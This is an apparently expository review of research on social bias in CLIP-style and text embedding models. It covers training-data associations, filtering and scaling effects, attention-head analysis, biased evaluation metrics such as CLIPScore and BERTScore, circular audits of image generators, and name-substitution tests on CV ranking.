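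Three models that can describe pictures labeled perceived gender and race in a sample of several million boxes. Classifiers were trained mainly on the boxes where all three models agreed, then run on the whole collection. The gender classifier matched the existing labels in PHASE 95% of the time and those in FACET 90%. The race classifier was right for 87.4% of its own test pictures, but this test was easier because it included only pictures on which the three models had already agreed.

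Men appear in 42% of the boxes and women in 35%. White people appear in about 28%, roughly four times the share for Black people, the next largest group. Race is unclear in more than half of the boxes.

Girrbach and colleagues then searched the captions for 63 crime-related words and compared each group's share of the matching pictures with its share of the whole collection. Men appeared 57% more often than expected, Black people 51% more often, and Middle Eastern people 206% more often, or about three times as often as expected. Latino, Southeast Asian and South Asian people appeared between 13% and 20% more often, while White and East Asian people each appeared 22% less often. If men and women were equally common in the whole collection, an excess of 57% would mean that men made up almost 79% of the people in the matching pictures.

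A caption with a crime word may accompany a picture of a suspect, a detective, a victim or an actor in a crime series, so these figures don't show how often captions describe the person pictured as a criminal. This distinction may have little effect on what an encoder learns, since contrastive training moves a word's embedding closer to those of the people pictured with it, whatever their role.

The figure for Middle Eastern people fits the earlier finding that OpenCLIP places their faces unusually close to "terrorist". Girrbach and colleagues say their results confirm those of Agarwal and colleagues, but the results for race match poorly. In Agarwal and colleagues' test, CLIP gave crime-related labels to white faces more often than to Black ones, though OpenAI had trained that model on different data.

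### From captions to CLIP's associations

To measure bias transfer, Girrbach and colleagues took 2,261 words for kinds of people, such as "sailor" and "homeowner", that appear at least 100 times in LAION-400M. For each word, they took the pictures that have it in their captions and show only women or only men, and calculated the share showing women. They then measured how strongly CLIP models trained on LAION-400M associate the word with women. Their score is SC-EAT, but with one word and two sets of pictures instead of one face and two sets of words. A positive score means the word is closer on average to pictures of women than to pictures of men.

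A linear fit explains between 57% and 71% of the variance in this score, depending on the test pictures. The fit was best with pictures from LAION-400M and weaker with the scenes in PHASE and the artificial faces in CausalFace. The CLIP models had probably seen many of the LAION pictures in training, so the lower figures are a better guide to how well the fit holds for new pictures. The pattern held across 12 CLIP models but was weaker for the words in So-B-IT, many of which are adjectives that also describe things other than people.

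These percentages describe differences between words. If captions with "sailor" mostly accompany images of men and captions with "nurse" mostly accompany images of women, the line predicts which word CLIP will place closer to women. The percentages don't show whether CLIP exaggerates the imbalance. If CLIP doubled the strength of every word's association with men or women, or moved every word towards men by the same amount, the points would fit a line equally well, so the percentage would stay the same.

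A good fit also doesn't prove that these particular captions caused the associations, because other web collections probably pair the same jobs with the same genders. Girrbach and colleagues repeated the test with two versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion, measuring the share of women among 100 generated pictures for each word. The counts from LAION-400M explained 64% and 63% of the variance, although Stable Diffusion was trained on parts of the larger LAION-5B.

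Several things could account for the rest. A word can pick up a gender from other words that often appear near it, even if its own captions are balanced. The relationship may also be curved, though curved fits explained only one to three percentage points more of the variance. The PMI formula in the first section predicts that the association follows the logarithm of the odds of seeing a woman, which is nearly straight for shares between 20% and 80% but much steeper near 0% and 100%. Random error must also contribute, because the share of women is imprecise for rare words.

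The same test for race was inconclusive because too few captions combine these words with pictures of people who aren't white. The data overrepresent Black and Middle Eastern people in pictures with crime captions, but how much of this excess passes into the models is still unknown.

### Changing the data and training again

Experiments that change the training data give better evidence of cause. In *CLIP the Bias*, Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained more than 150 CLIP models on a billion image-caption pairs each. They trained some on the original web data and others on a balanced version in which men and women were equally common and gender was unrelated to occupation.

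The researchers measured two kinds of bias. Representation bias is a general preference for one gender, such as giving "man" a higher probability than "woman" for random pictures of objects. Association bias is the average difference in how strongly the model matches pictures of men and pictures of women with each occupation.

Balancing the data reduced both representation bias and association bias. Representation bias depended mostly on the data used last in training, even if this was only the final 10%. Association bias fell gradually as the total time spent on balanced data increased, whether that time came early or late. A short period of extra training on balanced data can therefore correct a general preference for men much more easily than it can remove the association between "nurse" and women.

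Balancing also can't remove every indirect association. A model may associate pilots with men because cockpits look like machinery, and machinery appears with men elsewhere in the data. When Alabdulmohsin and colleagues also balanced related words such as "computer" and "briefcase", representation bias fell further, but association bias was higher than with simple balancing. They suggest that the extra requirements competed with the original ones.

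Google used these methods on the training data for SigLIP 2. *SigLIP 2* (2025) reports a representation bias of 7.3%, compared with 35.5% for an original SigLIP model of the same size. A bias of 35.5% means that the model associates about 85.5% of random pictures more strongly with "men" than with "women". Google also trained SigLIP 2 on more languages and with additional objectives, so balancing may not explain the whole improvement. A model with strong stereotypes can still score low on this measure if those favouring men and those favouring women cancel out.

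### Comparing 131 models

Few researchers can afford to train so many models, so most compare existing ones. Ghate and colleagues, who ran the 26 association tests on 131 CLIP models described earlier, used a regression to predict the effect size $d$ from each model's training data, architecture and size. They grouped the models' 26 training datasets into families.

Models trained on DFN data had effect sizes 0.608 higher on average than models trained on CC12M, a collection of 12 million image-text pairs whose makers had replaced people's names with a placeholder. Seven other families of training data also differed significantly from CC12M, with increases between 0.314 and 0.399. Architecture, number of parameters and number of training pairs had no significant effect.

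A neural network selected good image-caption pairs for DFN, and Ghate and colleagues conclude that filtering for quality tends to increase bias. The other families support this less well. DataComp was filtered from a larger pool called CommonPool, but its coefficient was lower (0.360 versus 0.399).

The regression also combines social tests with harmless ones. The average effect size was 1.34 for flowers and insects, 0.25 for race and 0.01 for age. On the two harmless tests, models that performed better on ordinary image tasks also had larger effects, with correlations between 0.44 and 0.82. A dataset can therefore appear to increase bias when it only makes the model more capable.

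The social tests had no such consistent pattern. For race, the correlation with performance was clearly positive only when the test used pictures alone (0.35). For gender, it was −0.51 when the test used pictures of people and written attributes, so better models associated women less strongly with pleasantness relative to men. The study is good evidence that training data matters more than architecture or size for this combined score. Showing that filtering makes social bias worse would require a separate regression for the social tests.

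### What a CLIP filter removes

Counting the pictures that a filter removes avoids this problem. Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024), in *Who's in and who's out?*, applied DataComp's CLIP filter to 12.8 million pairs from CommonPool. The filter keeps the 30% of pairs with the highest cosine similarity between picture and caption, here at least 0.243.

In a sample of about 11,000 pictures showing a single face, Amazon's face-analysis software labelled 42.1% more faces as male than as female. After filtering, the surplus was 63.9%, and the share of faces labelled male had risen from about 59% to 62%. The filter removed pictures of older women and younger men at especially high rates.

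Hong and colleagues grouped faces by their similarity, in CLIP's own embedding space, to photographs of people of known race. Pictures in the Asian group passed the CLIP filter least often, followed by those in the white, Latino and Black groups, so not every minority group lost a larger share of its pictures than the white group. Captions containing words such as "lesbian", "gay" or "transgender" passed less often than those with other identity words.

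Language made a larger difference. English captions made up 35.5% of a random sample, and 48% of them passed the filter. At an overall pass rate of 30%, English captions would make up about 57% of the filtered data.

The filter also favoured some stereotypes. Captions with "technology" or "career" passed more often if they also had a word for a man, while those with "queen" or "girl" passed more often with a word for a woman. Suppose a caption about a doctor has a cosine of 0.25 with a picture of a man, and an equally accurate caption has a cosine of 0.23 with a picture of a woman. If the filter's cutoff falls between the two, it discards the second pair, and the next model is trained on one fewer example of a female doctor.

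Hong and colleagues caution that websites may write captions less carefully for some groups than for others, so a lower pass rate doesn't prove that CLIP responds to the group itself. The effect on the dataset is the same either way. LAION-400M was built with a similar filter, so some of the imbalance that Girrbach and colleagues counted may have come from CLIP rather than the web.

Filtering with a trained model is still common because it works well. *Understanding the Gain from Data Filtering in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) calls it a particularly effective way to clean image-caption data. *Data Selection Through Iterative Self-Filtering for Vision-Language Settings* (2026) describes a method in which a model helps select its own training data. The paper warns that such a model tends to choose examples that confirm what it has already learned, so the method mixes in other data.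 The paper also suggests using different filter settings for different groups.

### Why larger models can look fairer or less fair

Berg and colleagues compared nine CLIP models and found less bias in those trained on more data, whereas the study of 131 models found no effect of dataset size. Others suspected that more data makes bias worse, and *On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps* (2023) tested this by comparing models with the same architecture trained on LAION-400M and on its two-billion-pair successor. According to Girrbach and colleagues, Birhane and colleagues found in 2024 that larger datasets can strengthen stereotypes, such as the labelling of Black and Latino men as "criminal".

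Al Sahili and colleagues compared OpenAI's CLIP with OpenCLIP, using a smaller and a larger encoder from each family. They define skew as the difference between two groups' rates of receiving a label, divided by the lower rate. The table gives their results for crime-related labels on FairFace. Their paper does not report the gap between men and women in percentage points, but it can be estimated from the other figures if the two groups are the same size.

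| Model | Training pairs | Faces given a crime label (%) | Gender skew | Gender gap (points) | Race skew |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, smaller | 400 million | 8 | 1.19 | 6 | 1.81 |
| CLIP, larger | 400 million | 13 | 0.23 | 3 | 5.28 |
| OpenCLIP, smaller | 400 million | 6 | 0.45 | 2 | 1.64 |
| OpenCLIP, larger | 400 million | 3 | 2.18 | 3 | 2.76 |
| OpenCLIP, smaller | 2 billion | 5 | 1.07 | 3 | 1.30 |
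| OpenCLIP, larger | 2 billion | 3 | 2.65 | 3 | 4.02 |

The larger encoder had a much lower gender skew in CLIP but a much higher one in OpenCLIP. The larger OpenCLIP models also gave fewer people a crime label, and dividing by a smaller rate makes the skew larger. In percentage points, the gap between men and women hardly changed in OpenCLIP. In CLIP, the gender gap shrank on both scales, although the race skew nearly tripled.

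In a table by Al Sahili and colleagues, 14 bias scores rose and 10 fell when OpenCLIP's training data grew from 400 million to two billion pairs. The scores cover two encoder sizes, two test collections and six measures. Al Sahili and colleagues nevertheless write that every measure of bias got worse. They also write in the abstract that replacing OpenAI's data with LAION's improves gender fairness and increases racial skew, but the change had the opposite effects for crime labels from the larger encoder on FairFace.

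The reports also conflict because larger models often have better training data. In *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026) tested 194 public models on spurious correlations, which are cues that often accompany the right answer but don't determine it. In one test, models classify celebrity photographs from the CelebA dataset by whether the person has blonde hair. An encoder that relies on the association between blonde hair and women will do badly on blond men. The score is the lowest accuracy among the four groups formed by gender and hair colour.

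Across all the models, those with more parameters tended to be fairer by this score, with a rank correlation of 0.48. This advantage disappeared when Sarridis and colleagues compared models that differed only in encoder size. The larger model had a lower score in 16 of 26 comparisons, and the average change was −0.56 percentage points. The same increases in size improved ImageNet accuracy in 25 of 26 comparisons. In one series of four CLIP models, the CelebA scores from smallest to largest were 83.3%, 84.4%, 78.9% and 87.6%, so a study of just two of these models could have found the larger one either more or less fair.

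The size of the training dataset was a more consistent predictor, with a correlation of 0.57 on CelebA. Sarridis and colleagues also report that careful data selection can improve the worst group's accuracy by up to 25 points. That figure compares two training datasets on UrbanCars, a test about cars and their backgrounds that involves no social groups. On CelebA, the same two datasets had almost identical averages, 78.0% and 77.7%.

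Models trained on DFN data can look fair in one study and biased in another. Those trained on DFN-5B had the best average CelebA score of any dataset, 86.2%, yet the DFN family had the largest effect sizes in the study by Ghate and colleagues. CelebA measures unequal performance, while the association tests measure how strongly the embeddings link groups with ideas. More and better data may help an encoder both recognise uncommon cases, such as blond men, and learn common stereotypes more thoroughly.

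Other results fit this explanation. In the study of 43 CLIP models, human-like impressions of trustworthiness became clear only in models trained on the largest dataset. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues found that longer training on unbalanced data strengthened the association between gender and occupation but made little difference to the general preference for men. *SigLIP 2* reports that this preference is weaker in larger models. Any claim about whether bigger models are fairer therefore needs to specify the measure and whether the training data stayed the same.

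### Tracing gender bias to attention heads

Bias learned from the data must be stored somewhere in the encoder. CLIP's image encoder divides a picture into patches and processes them in layers. Each layer contains several attention heads, which combine information from different patches and add the result to a running total. The final embedding is therefore a sum of contributions, and researchers can compare each one with the embedding of a text.

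In *Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder*, Yasser, Phunjanna and colleagues (2026) examined a model with 384 attention heads in 24 layers. They used 25,416 FACET pictures of people in 42 occupations. For each head and occupation, they averaged the head's contributions and measured the cosine similarity between that average and text embeddings for the occupation and for groups such as "woman" or "older person". They selected heads that leaned clearly towards one group and also carried some information about the occupation.

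This gave four heads for gender, all in the last three layers. To switch off a head, they replaced its contribution with its average over all the pictures, so that it no longer varied from picture to picture. They measured bias with Cramér's V, which is 0 if the predicted occupations are unrelated to gender and 1 if the relationship is as strong as possible.

Switching off the four heads lowered V from 0.381 to 0.362 and raised accuracy from 64.3% to 64.7%. Switching off four random heads from the same layers left V at 0.381 on average. The effect on doctors was much larger. Before the change, the model labelled 78.2% of female doctors as nurses and 13.4% as doctors. Afterwards, it labelled 55.3% as nurses and 29.6% as doctors. The figures for men hardly changed. A single head in the last layer accounted for most of the improvement.

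The comparison with random heads favors the selected heads. Yasser and colleagues tried 2,400 combinations of selection thresholds and kept the one that reduced bias most without lowering accuracy, using the same pictures on which they reported the results. They did no such search for the random heads. A test on new pictures would show how much of the effect comes from the search.

Even taken at face value, the four heads explain only about 5% of the overall V. Switching them off also lowered accuracy for nurses by 5.4 percentage points, because the model became more likely to label nurses as doctors. For age, switching off the three selected heads lowered V only from 0.224 to 0.222. Age bias may be spread across more of the network, or this method may be poor at finding it. The head with the largest effect on gender bias was also one of the three selected for age, and switching it off slightly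 increased age bias among security guards.

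## Biased scores for captions and generated images

Developers use CLIPScore and similar measures to compare captioning models and image generators, and sometimes to train them. If the encoder used to compute the score is biased towards a stereotype, a system that repeats the stereotype can score higher than one that doesn't.

### Captions with the wrong gender

The picture that scored 0.75 with the wrong caption and 0.72 with the right one is one of 92,049 that Qiu and colleagues collected for 88 professions, 52 activities and 39 objects. Most came from web searches for the correct caption, such as "a woman who is an editor", and two people removed any that didn't fit.

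The cosine gap in that example was only 0.012, and other wrong captions outscored the right ones by similarly small margins. For a picture of a male nurse, "a man who is a nurse" scored 0.670 and "a woman who is a nurse" scored 0.712, which are cosines of 0.268 and 0.285 after dividing by 2.5. For a female chef, the cosines were 0.244 for the right caption and 0.252 for the wrong one.

Qiu and colleagues call a concept biased if CLIPScore picks the right caption significantly more often for one gender than for the other. By this definition, 52% of the professions, 62% of the activities and 51% of the objects were biased, or 55% overall. A concept can count as biased even if CLIPScore rarely gets the gender wrong, so these percentages are not error rates. With 200 pictures of each gender, for example, accuracies of 99% for one and 95% for the other would differ significantly.

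The biased concepts don't all follow stereotypes, either. CLIPScore was more accurate for men with "miner" and "plumber", and for women with "secretary" and "makeup artist". But it was more accurate for women on about two-thirds of the concepts on the published list, including "soldier", "surgeon" and "gun". CLIP may give captions with "woman" slightly higher scores in general, or it may recognise women more accurately. "Nurse" isn't on the list, despite the example above.

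No concepts were biased under older metrics, which count the words a caption shares with a human-written reference. The test's design guaranteed this result because every reference contained the correct gender word.

### Choosing and training captioners with the score

Qiu and colleagues tested CLIPScore on captions from FIBER, a model that got the gender wrong in 6.3% of its captions for their pictures. They corrected these errors by swapping "man" and "woman", then compared the scores of the two versions. Both averaged 66.2 out of 100, but the incorrect caption scored higher for 53.7% of the pictures, so the correct one won slightly less often than it would by chance. This was a hard test, because it used only pictures that had already misled one model. For pictures with objects, the corrected caption scored higher 60% of the time.

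They also trained FIBER to write higher-scoring captions. At each step the model wrote five captions for a picture, and training gave more weight to those with higher scores. With CLIPScore as the reward, the average score on their pictures rose from 69.7 to 72.7, and gender errors rose from 6.3% to 6.8% of captions, a small but statistically significant increase. On the COCO photographs, gender errors rose from 1.4% to 1.6%, well within the margin of error.

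The proposed repair is to add CLIPScore to CIDEr, one of the older metrics. The sum had no biased concepts, and it agreed with expert ratings slightly better than CLIPScore alone (a rank correlation of 0.538 instead of 0.515). But CIDEr dominates the sum. For the male nurse, CIDEr gave the right caption 7.00 and the wrong one 3.00, so CLIPScore's error of 0.04 could not change the order. The repair works only if someone has already written a reference caption with the correct gender, so it gives up CLIPScore's main advantage, which is that it needs no reference.

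### Captions that fit the stereotype but not the picture

A caption can also be wrong about what a person is like. *VLStereoSet* (Zhou, Lai and Jiang, 2022) contains 1,028 pictures, each with three captions: one that fits a stereotype ("My sister is caring"), one that contradicts it ("My sister is rude") and one that is nonsense ("My sister is hi"). Half the pictures contradict the stereotype, so the second caption is correct for them.

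CLIP chose the stereotyped caption for 45.7% of the pictures that contradicted a stereotype, the highest rate among six models. The paper compares this with the 33.3% expected from a random choice among three captions, but that baseline is too low. CLIP chose one of the two meaningful captions for 88% of all the pictures, so a random choice between those two would have produced the stereotyped one about 44% of the time. CLIP therefore did only slightly worse than chance. The same calculation gives 43% for ALBEF, another image and text model, which chose the stereotyped caption only 32.3% of the time.

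The paper also tried to separate bias in the text from bias in the match between text and picture. Replacing "sister" with "sibling" usually made the stereotyped caption less likely, and so did replacing the picture with a blank one, which suggests that both contribute. But the analysis included only cases where the model had already chosen the stereotyped caption, and in those cases almost any change will tend to lower that caption's probability.

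### Pronouns in text metrics

*BERTScore is Unfair* (Sun, He and colleagues, 2022) tested BERTScore, which compares sentences without an image, on references that leave gender open, such as "The CEO helped the nurse because the nurse needed help". Two candidates, ending in "because she needed help" and "because he needed help", deserve the same score. With scores rescaled so that the lowest in the test was 0 and the highest 100, BERTScore gave the "she" version 72.5 and the "he" version 53.4. When the sentence was about a senior manager, the "he" version got 71.0 and the "she" version 44.4.

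The bias probably comes from the word-by-word matching, since the pronoun has no counterpart in the reference and has to pair with some other word. In an example from MoverScore, a related metric, "she" matched "nurse" while "he" matched only "the". An association between "she" and "nurse" in BERT's embeddings therefore directly raises the score.

Across 396 pairs of sentences, the average absolute difference in score between the two pronouns was about 7 to 21 points for five metrics based on language models, and under 1.3 points for five older ones. These averages include differences that go against the stereotype. The older metrics showed smaller differences partly because they are crude. Neither pronoun appears in the reference, so they count both as equally wrong.

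Sun and colleagues reduced bias in BERTScore by replacing the version of BERT behind it with one trained on text in which gender words had been swapped. The metric's average difference fell from 4.4 to 2.1 points, and its correlation with human ratings of translations barely changed (0.796 to 0.794).

### Typical pictures that don't match the prompt

Image generators raise a similar problem, because a picture can look typical of its subject but not match the prompt. Roy, Bhatia and Eger (2026), in *Prototypicality Bias Reveals Blindspots in Multimodal Evaluation Metrics*, built a test from pairs of pictures. For example, one prompt asks for an animal near a pond with exactly two bamboo stalks. The correct picture shows an untypical animal, such as a penguin, with two stalks, while the wrong picture shows a more typical animal, such as a robin, with a different number of stalks.

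An image generator was used to make 31,375 pairs covering animals, objects and people, of which 19,467 passed an automatic check. Several scorers were then tested on 1,000 samples. A scorer failed whenever it gave the wrong picture a score at least as high as the correct one's.

| Scorer | How it works | Failures (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | Cosine between picture and prompt | 71.6 |
| PickScore | Trained on people's choices between generated pictures | 70.2 |
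| VQAScore | Uses a model that answers questions about pictures | over 45 |
| GPT-4o | Gives a mark when asked how well the picture fits | over 45 |
| ProtoScore | Trained by Roy and colleagues on similar pairs | 31.6 |
| GPT-5 | Gives a mark when asked how well the picture fits | 24.1 |

The human judges always preferred the correct picture. A scorer that couldn't detect the error and had no preference for typical animals would fail half the time, so CLIPScore's 71.6% failure rate suggests that it both misses the error and favours typical animals. Reversed pairs, in which the correct picture shows a typical animal and the wrong one an untypical animal, would show how much each fault contributes.

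GPT-5 did better than its result suggests. When it failed on animals and objects, the average difference between its two scores was zero, so it had given both images the same score instead of preferring the wrong one. ProtoScore's result may overstate its ability, because it is built on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which also checked the test images, and was trained on 10,000 pairs made the same way as the test images.

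The pairs showing people are the most relevant to social bias and also the least convincing. In these pairs, a rich American or an intelligent Christian counts as typical, and a poor American or a powerful gay person as untypical. A picture can convey religion or sexual orientation only through clothing and symbols, which are often stereotypes themselves. On a scale from 0 to 1, the human judges gave the "correct" pictures of people an average of only 0.50, compared with 0.89 for animals. The average VQAScore was higher for the correct pictures of animals and objects, but higher for the wrong pictures of people (0.70 against 0.64), which is at least consistent with a social stereotype.

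### Scores for cultural fit

To be culturally accurate, a picture may need details that the prompt doesn't mention. For example, a picture of a Hindu wedding should normally include a sacred fire, even if the prompt mentions only the bride and groom exchanging vows. In *CULTURALFRAMES*, Nayak, Bhatia and colleagues (2025) tested whether automatic scores account for such details. They wrote 983 prompts about family life, greetings, etiquette, religion and important dates in ten countries, and used four image generators to produce 3,637 pictures from them. Three people from the relevant country rated each picture, and 44% of their ratings for fit with the prompt were below full marks.

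The best automatic score had a rank correlation of only 0.31 with the human ratings, and CLIPScore was consistently weak. The raters didn't agree closely either, with a correlation of 0.38 between them. The best score therefore came fairly close to an individual rater's level of agreement, though a good score should match the average of several people better than one person matches another.

*CuRe* (Rege, Nie and colleagues, 2025) covers 300 cultural items from 64 countries, such as banku, a kind of dumpling from Ghana. Three people from each country rated pictures from three generators, including on how likely they would be to find such an image in their country. The table shows how well the automatic scores correlated with their answers. The cosines come from SigLIP 2.

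| Score | FLUX.1 dev | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | Stable Diffusion 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine with the country | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Cosine with the item's name | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| Average of two cosines | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| Cosine with real photographs | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash's mark | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.17 |

The third row is a score that Rege and colleagues propose. For a picture $I$, it averages the cosine with the item's name and the cosine with its category and country:

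$$\frac{\cos(I,\text{"banku"})+\cos(I,\text{"dumpling from Ghana"})}{2}$$

They report "much stronger correlations" for their scores than for earlier ones, which is true of earlier scores that compare a picture only with its country. The gain over the plain cosine with the item's name is only 0.02 to 0.05. All the scores except the cosine with the country did better on the narrower question of how similar the picture was to four real photographs of the item. On that question, the cosine with real photographs reached a correlation of 0.44 to 0.51. Encoders seem better at recognising what a thing looks like than at judging whether it belongs in a particular place.

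A score can rise while a picture gets worse. *Exposing Blindspots* (Seo, Ismaila and colleagues, 2025) had image-editing models change pictures five times in a row to represent a given country. CLIPScore stayed level or rose slightly, while ratings from people who knew the country fell sharply. Those ratings combine cultural fit with image quality, so part of the fall may come from damage caused by repeated editing, which CLIPScore also did not reflect.

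### Large multimodal models as judges

Models that can read a picture and reason about it in words are clearly better at spotting a wrong number of objects, but their advantage on cultural fit is smaller. In the ten-country study, UnifiedReward, a fairly small model trained on people's ratings and choices, had the best score for fit with the prompt. VIEScore, which uses the much larger GPT-4o to give a mark and an explanation, was almost level at 0.30. UnifiedReward's base model reached only 0.17 without that training, so training on human judgements made more difference than size, even though the training didn't focus on culture.

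When Nayak and colleagues gave GPT-4o the guidelines they had written for human raters, its correlation rose only from 0.30 to 0.32. Its explanations often missed what bothered people. Four language models rated how well these explanations matched the raters' reasons, and the average was 2.19 out of 5, or 2.37 with the guidelines. Gemini 2.0 Flash made similar mistakes in the CuRe study, such as praising a picture of Chuseok, a Korean festival, for its accuracy to Chinese culture.

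Looking up facts before scoring an image may help. Seo and colleagues built a scoring method that retrieves text from Wikipedia, turns it into yes-or-no questions and has a multimodal model answer them from the picture. Given an original picture and three edited versions, the method agreed with people on the best one 73.8% of the time and on the worst 83.7%, compared with 25% by chance. But people tended to prefer the original, so a rule that always chose it as best might also do well.

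Developers should be careful about treating such scores as proof of improvement. Nayak and colleagues had a language model add cultural details to 200 prompts and reported that the new pictures were better because VIEScore rose from 7.3 to 8.4. They reported no human ratings of those pictures, and their own study had found that VIEScore agrees only modestly with people. The judges in these studies date from 2025 or earlier, so newer models may do better.

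### Auditing a generator with its own encoder

Several versions of Stable Diffusion use a CLIP text encoder to process the prompt. If an auditor uses CLIP to score the pictures, the same associations can affect both the pictures and their scores.

*Bias Begets Bias* shows how the encoder can affect the pictures. Suppose "nurse" has nearly the same embedding as "woman nurse", and small changes in an embedding cause only small changes in what the generator draws. The pictures for the two prompts will then be nearly the same. Let $D$ measure how different two sets of pictures are, from 0 for identical to 1 for no overlap. If pictures of female and male nurses are almost entirely distinct, then

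$$D(\text{nurse},\text{woman nurse})\le\varepsilon,\quad D(\text{woman nurse},\text{man nurse})\ge 1-\varepsilon$$

$$\Rightarrow\quad D(\text{nurse},\text{man nurse})\ge 1-2\varepsilon$$

With $\varepsilon$ at 0.1, the pictures for "nurse" overlap by at most 20% with those for "man nurse". The proof requires extremely close embeddings, as the paper acknowledges, so the paper's experiment is more persuasive. A generator trained from scratch on balanced pictures, but with "nurse" placed closer to "woman" in its text embeddings, produced mostly pictures of female nurses.

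A generator that draws mostly one gender can get a higher CLIPScore. The average gender gaps in cosine mentioned earlier, 0.02 in favour of men for "doctor" and 0.061 in favour of women for "nurse", come from the same paper. If those gaps held for generated pictures, a generator that drew only male doctors would average 0.01 higher in cosine than one that drew equal numbers of men and women, and one that drew only female nurses would average about 0.03 higher. A developer who chose by CLIPScore would pick the less balanced generator in both cases.

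Using CLIP to count the men and women in generated pictures can be circular too. Auditors often use it as a zero-shot labeller with the captions "A photo of a female" and "A photo of a male", as *On Measuring Fairness in Generative Models* (2023) describes. Others compare the generated pictures with labelled photographs in CLIP's embedding space, and *Survey of Bias In Text-to-Image Generation* (Wan, Subramonian and colleagues, 2024) lists several such audits. If CLIP associates stethoscopes with men, the generator may draw more men with stethoscopes, and CLIP may then label an ambiguous figure with a stethoscope as male. The audit would exaggerate the imbalance because of the association it was supposed to measure.

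How often this happens depends on how clear the pictures are. *Probing Intersectional Biases in Vision-Language Models with Counterfactual Examples* (2023) found that CLIP's gender labels very closely matched human annotators' labels. But the prompts used to generate the pictures stated the person's gender, as in "a Middle Eastern female construction worker", so most of the people were probably easy to label.

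*Word-Level Explanations for Analyzing Bias in Text-to-Image Models* (2023) used prompts about "a respected doctor at the hospital" and compared the gender labels that CLIP and DeepFace, a separate face-analysis program, gave to 140 people in the generated pictures. The two agreed on 84% of them, and the paper concludes that CLIP is "largely unbiased" as a classifier. But DeepFace labelled 13 people as female, while the published precision and recall imply that CLIP labelled about 33. The share of female doctors is therefore 9% using DeepFace and 24% using CLIP, so CLIP's labels make the generator look less biased. Without human labels, there is no way to tell which figure is closer to the truth.

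Some auditors check CLIP on labelled photographs first. *Interactive Discovery and Exploration of Visual Bias in Generative Text-to-Image Models* (2025) used 50 FairFace photographs per group and found that "beard" was closer to men than to women, as it should be. "Person" showed no significant difference between Latino and white faces, but a sample of 50 can easily miss a small difference, so the check is weak. Wolfe and Caliskan's test on FairFace, described earlier, found that CLIP was far more likely to prefer "a person" over every caption naming a race when the face was white.

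Switching to a different encoder doesn't necessarily remove the circularity, because the encoder and the generator may have learned from the same pictures. Rege and colleagues call this "generative entanglement". The Stable Diffusion models in their comparison had the highest scores from a CLIP model trained on LAION-2B, which was also part of Stable Diffusion's training data. They also ranked highest with OpenAI's CLIP and with SigLIP 2, so shared data can't be the only reason. But the oldest of them, Stable Diffusion 1.5, had an average score 0.021 higher than OpenAI's DALL-E 3 with the LAION encoder, compared with 0.007 higher with OpenAI's CLIP and 0.002 higher with SigLIP 2.

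## Biased document matching and hiring

Encoders are also used to compare documents, as when recruitment software ranks CVs by their cosine similarity to a job description. Researchers look for bias in these rankings with a substitution test. They change one detail in a CV that should not matter, embed both versions and compare their similarity to the same job description. CausalFace applies the same idea to images of artificial faces.

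### One CV with two names

Suppose a company wants an accountant, and two copies of a CV differ only in the first line, which is "Katie Williams" in one and "Latoya Williams" in the other. If $q$ is the embedding of the job description and $v_1$ and $v_2$ are the embeddings of the two copies, the effect of the name is

$$\Delta=\cos(v_1,q)-\cos(v_2,q)$$

With cosines of 0.704 and 0.700, $\Delta$ is 0.004. Whether this matters depends on the other applicants. If the company interviews ten people and the tenth-best of the others scores 0.702, Katie gets an interview and Latoya doesn't. If that applicant scores 0.650, both get one.

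A score gap between a single pair of names is weak evidence of racial bias, because changing almost any word moves an embedding a little. If a third copy, for "Emily Williams", also scores 0.700, the gap between Katie and Emily, two names common among white women, is as large as the gap between Katie and Latoya. A good test therefore uses many names and compares swaps between groups with swaps within a group. SEAT also uses given names, but it doesn't test the score that decides a ranking.

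### Names that outweigh the plot

Names can have a large effect on similarity, whoever they belong to. *What is in a name?*, by Manchanda and Shivaswamy, gives an example with three short stories. In the first, Alejandro examines an injured bird and feeds it. The second retells this plot in different words, with Jelani as the hero. In the third, Alejandro tracks the injured bird and eats it. Of 19 embedding models, 18 placed the first story closer to the third than to the second. For OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large, the first story's cosine similarity was 0.808 with the third and 0.741 with the second. The name is not the only possible reason, because the third story also repeats "the injured bird" from the first, where the second has "the wounded bird".

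A larger test used 50 sets of three paragraphs: an original, one with the same meaning but different names of people and places, and one with a different meaning but the same names. A good model should give the pairs with the same meaning higher cosine similarities, but the AUC was 0.114 for text-embedding-3-large and below 0.5 (chance) for every model except Google's. When a language model deleted the names first, the AUC rose to 0.980 for text-embedding-3-large and to at least 0.797 for all the others.

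Manchanda and Shivaswamy wrote these paragraphs so that names and meaning always conflict, which rarely happens in ordinary text. Deleting names helped much less on two standard tasks. All 19 models got better at detecting paraphrases, but their AUCs rose by only 0.001 to 0.055. When the models scored machine-written summaries, the rank correlation with human ratings rose for 17 models and fell for two. For text-embedding-3-large, it rose from 0.366 to 0.382.

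*What is in a name?* also replaced the names of people and countries in film summaries at random. Versions of the same summary had an average cosine similarity of 0.78 in text-embedding-3-large and 0.95 in gte-base. The paper treats anything below 1 as bias, which seems too strict. A summary with new names is about different people in a different country, and someone searching for articles about Albert Einstein needs an encoder that distinguishes his name from others. The tests also don't compare social groups, so they can't show whether one group's names lead to lower scores than another's.

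### Currencies and dialects

Small details such as the currency used in a text can also carry social information. Sudevan, Pal and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Currency Bias and Syntax Gap in Text Embedding Models*, tested 14 models on currency names, symbols and abbreviations. The models often failed to treat the three forms of the same currency as equivalent, and they linked some currencies more closely than others with stories of risk or poverty. Replacing one currency with another also changed predictions based on the embeddings, including predictions of whether a borrower would default on a loan.

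A changed prediction is evidence of bias only if the two texts describe the same value. A debt of 50,000 yen is far smaller than a debt of 50,000 dollars, so a lender should treat them differently. The number of changed predictions also depends on how many borrowers were close to the cut-off, just as the effect of a name depends on the other applicants.

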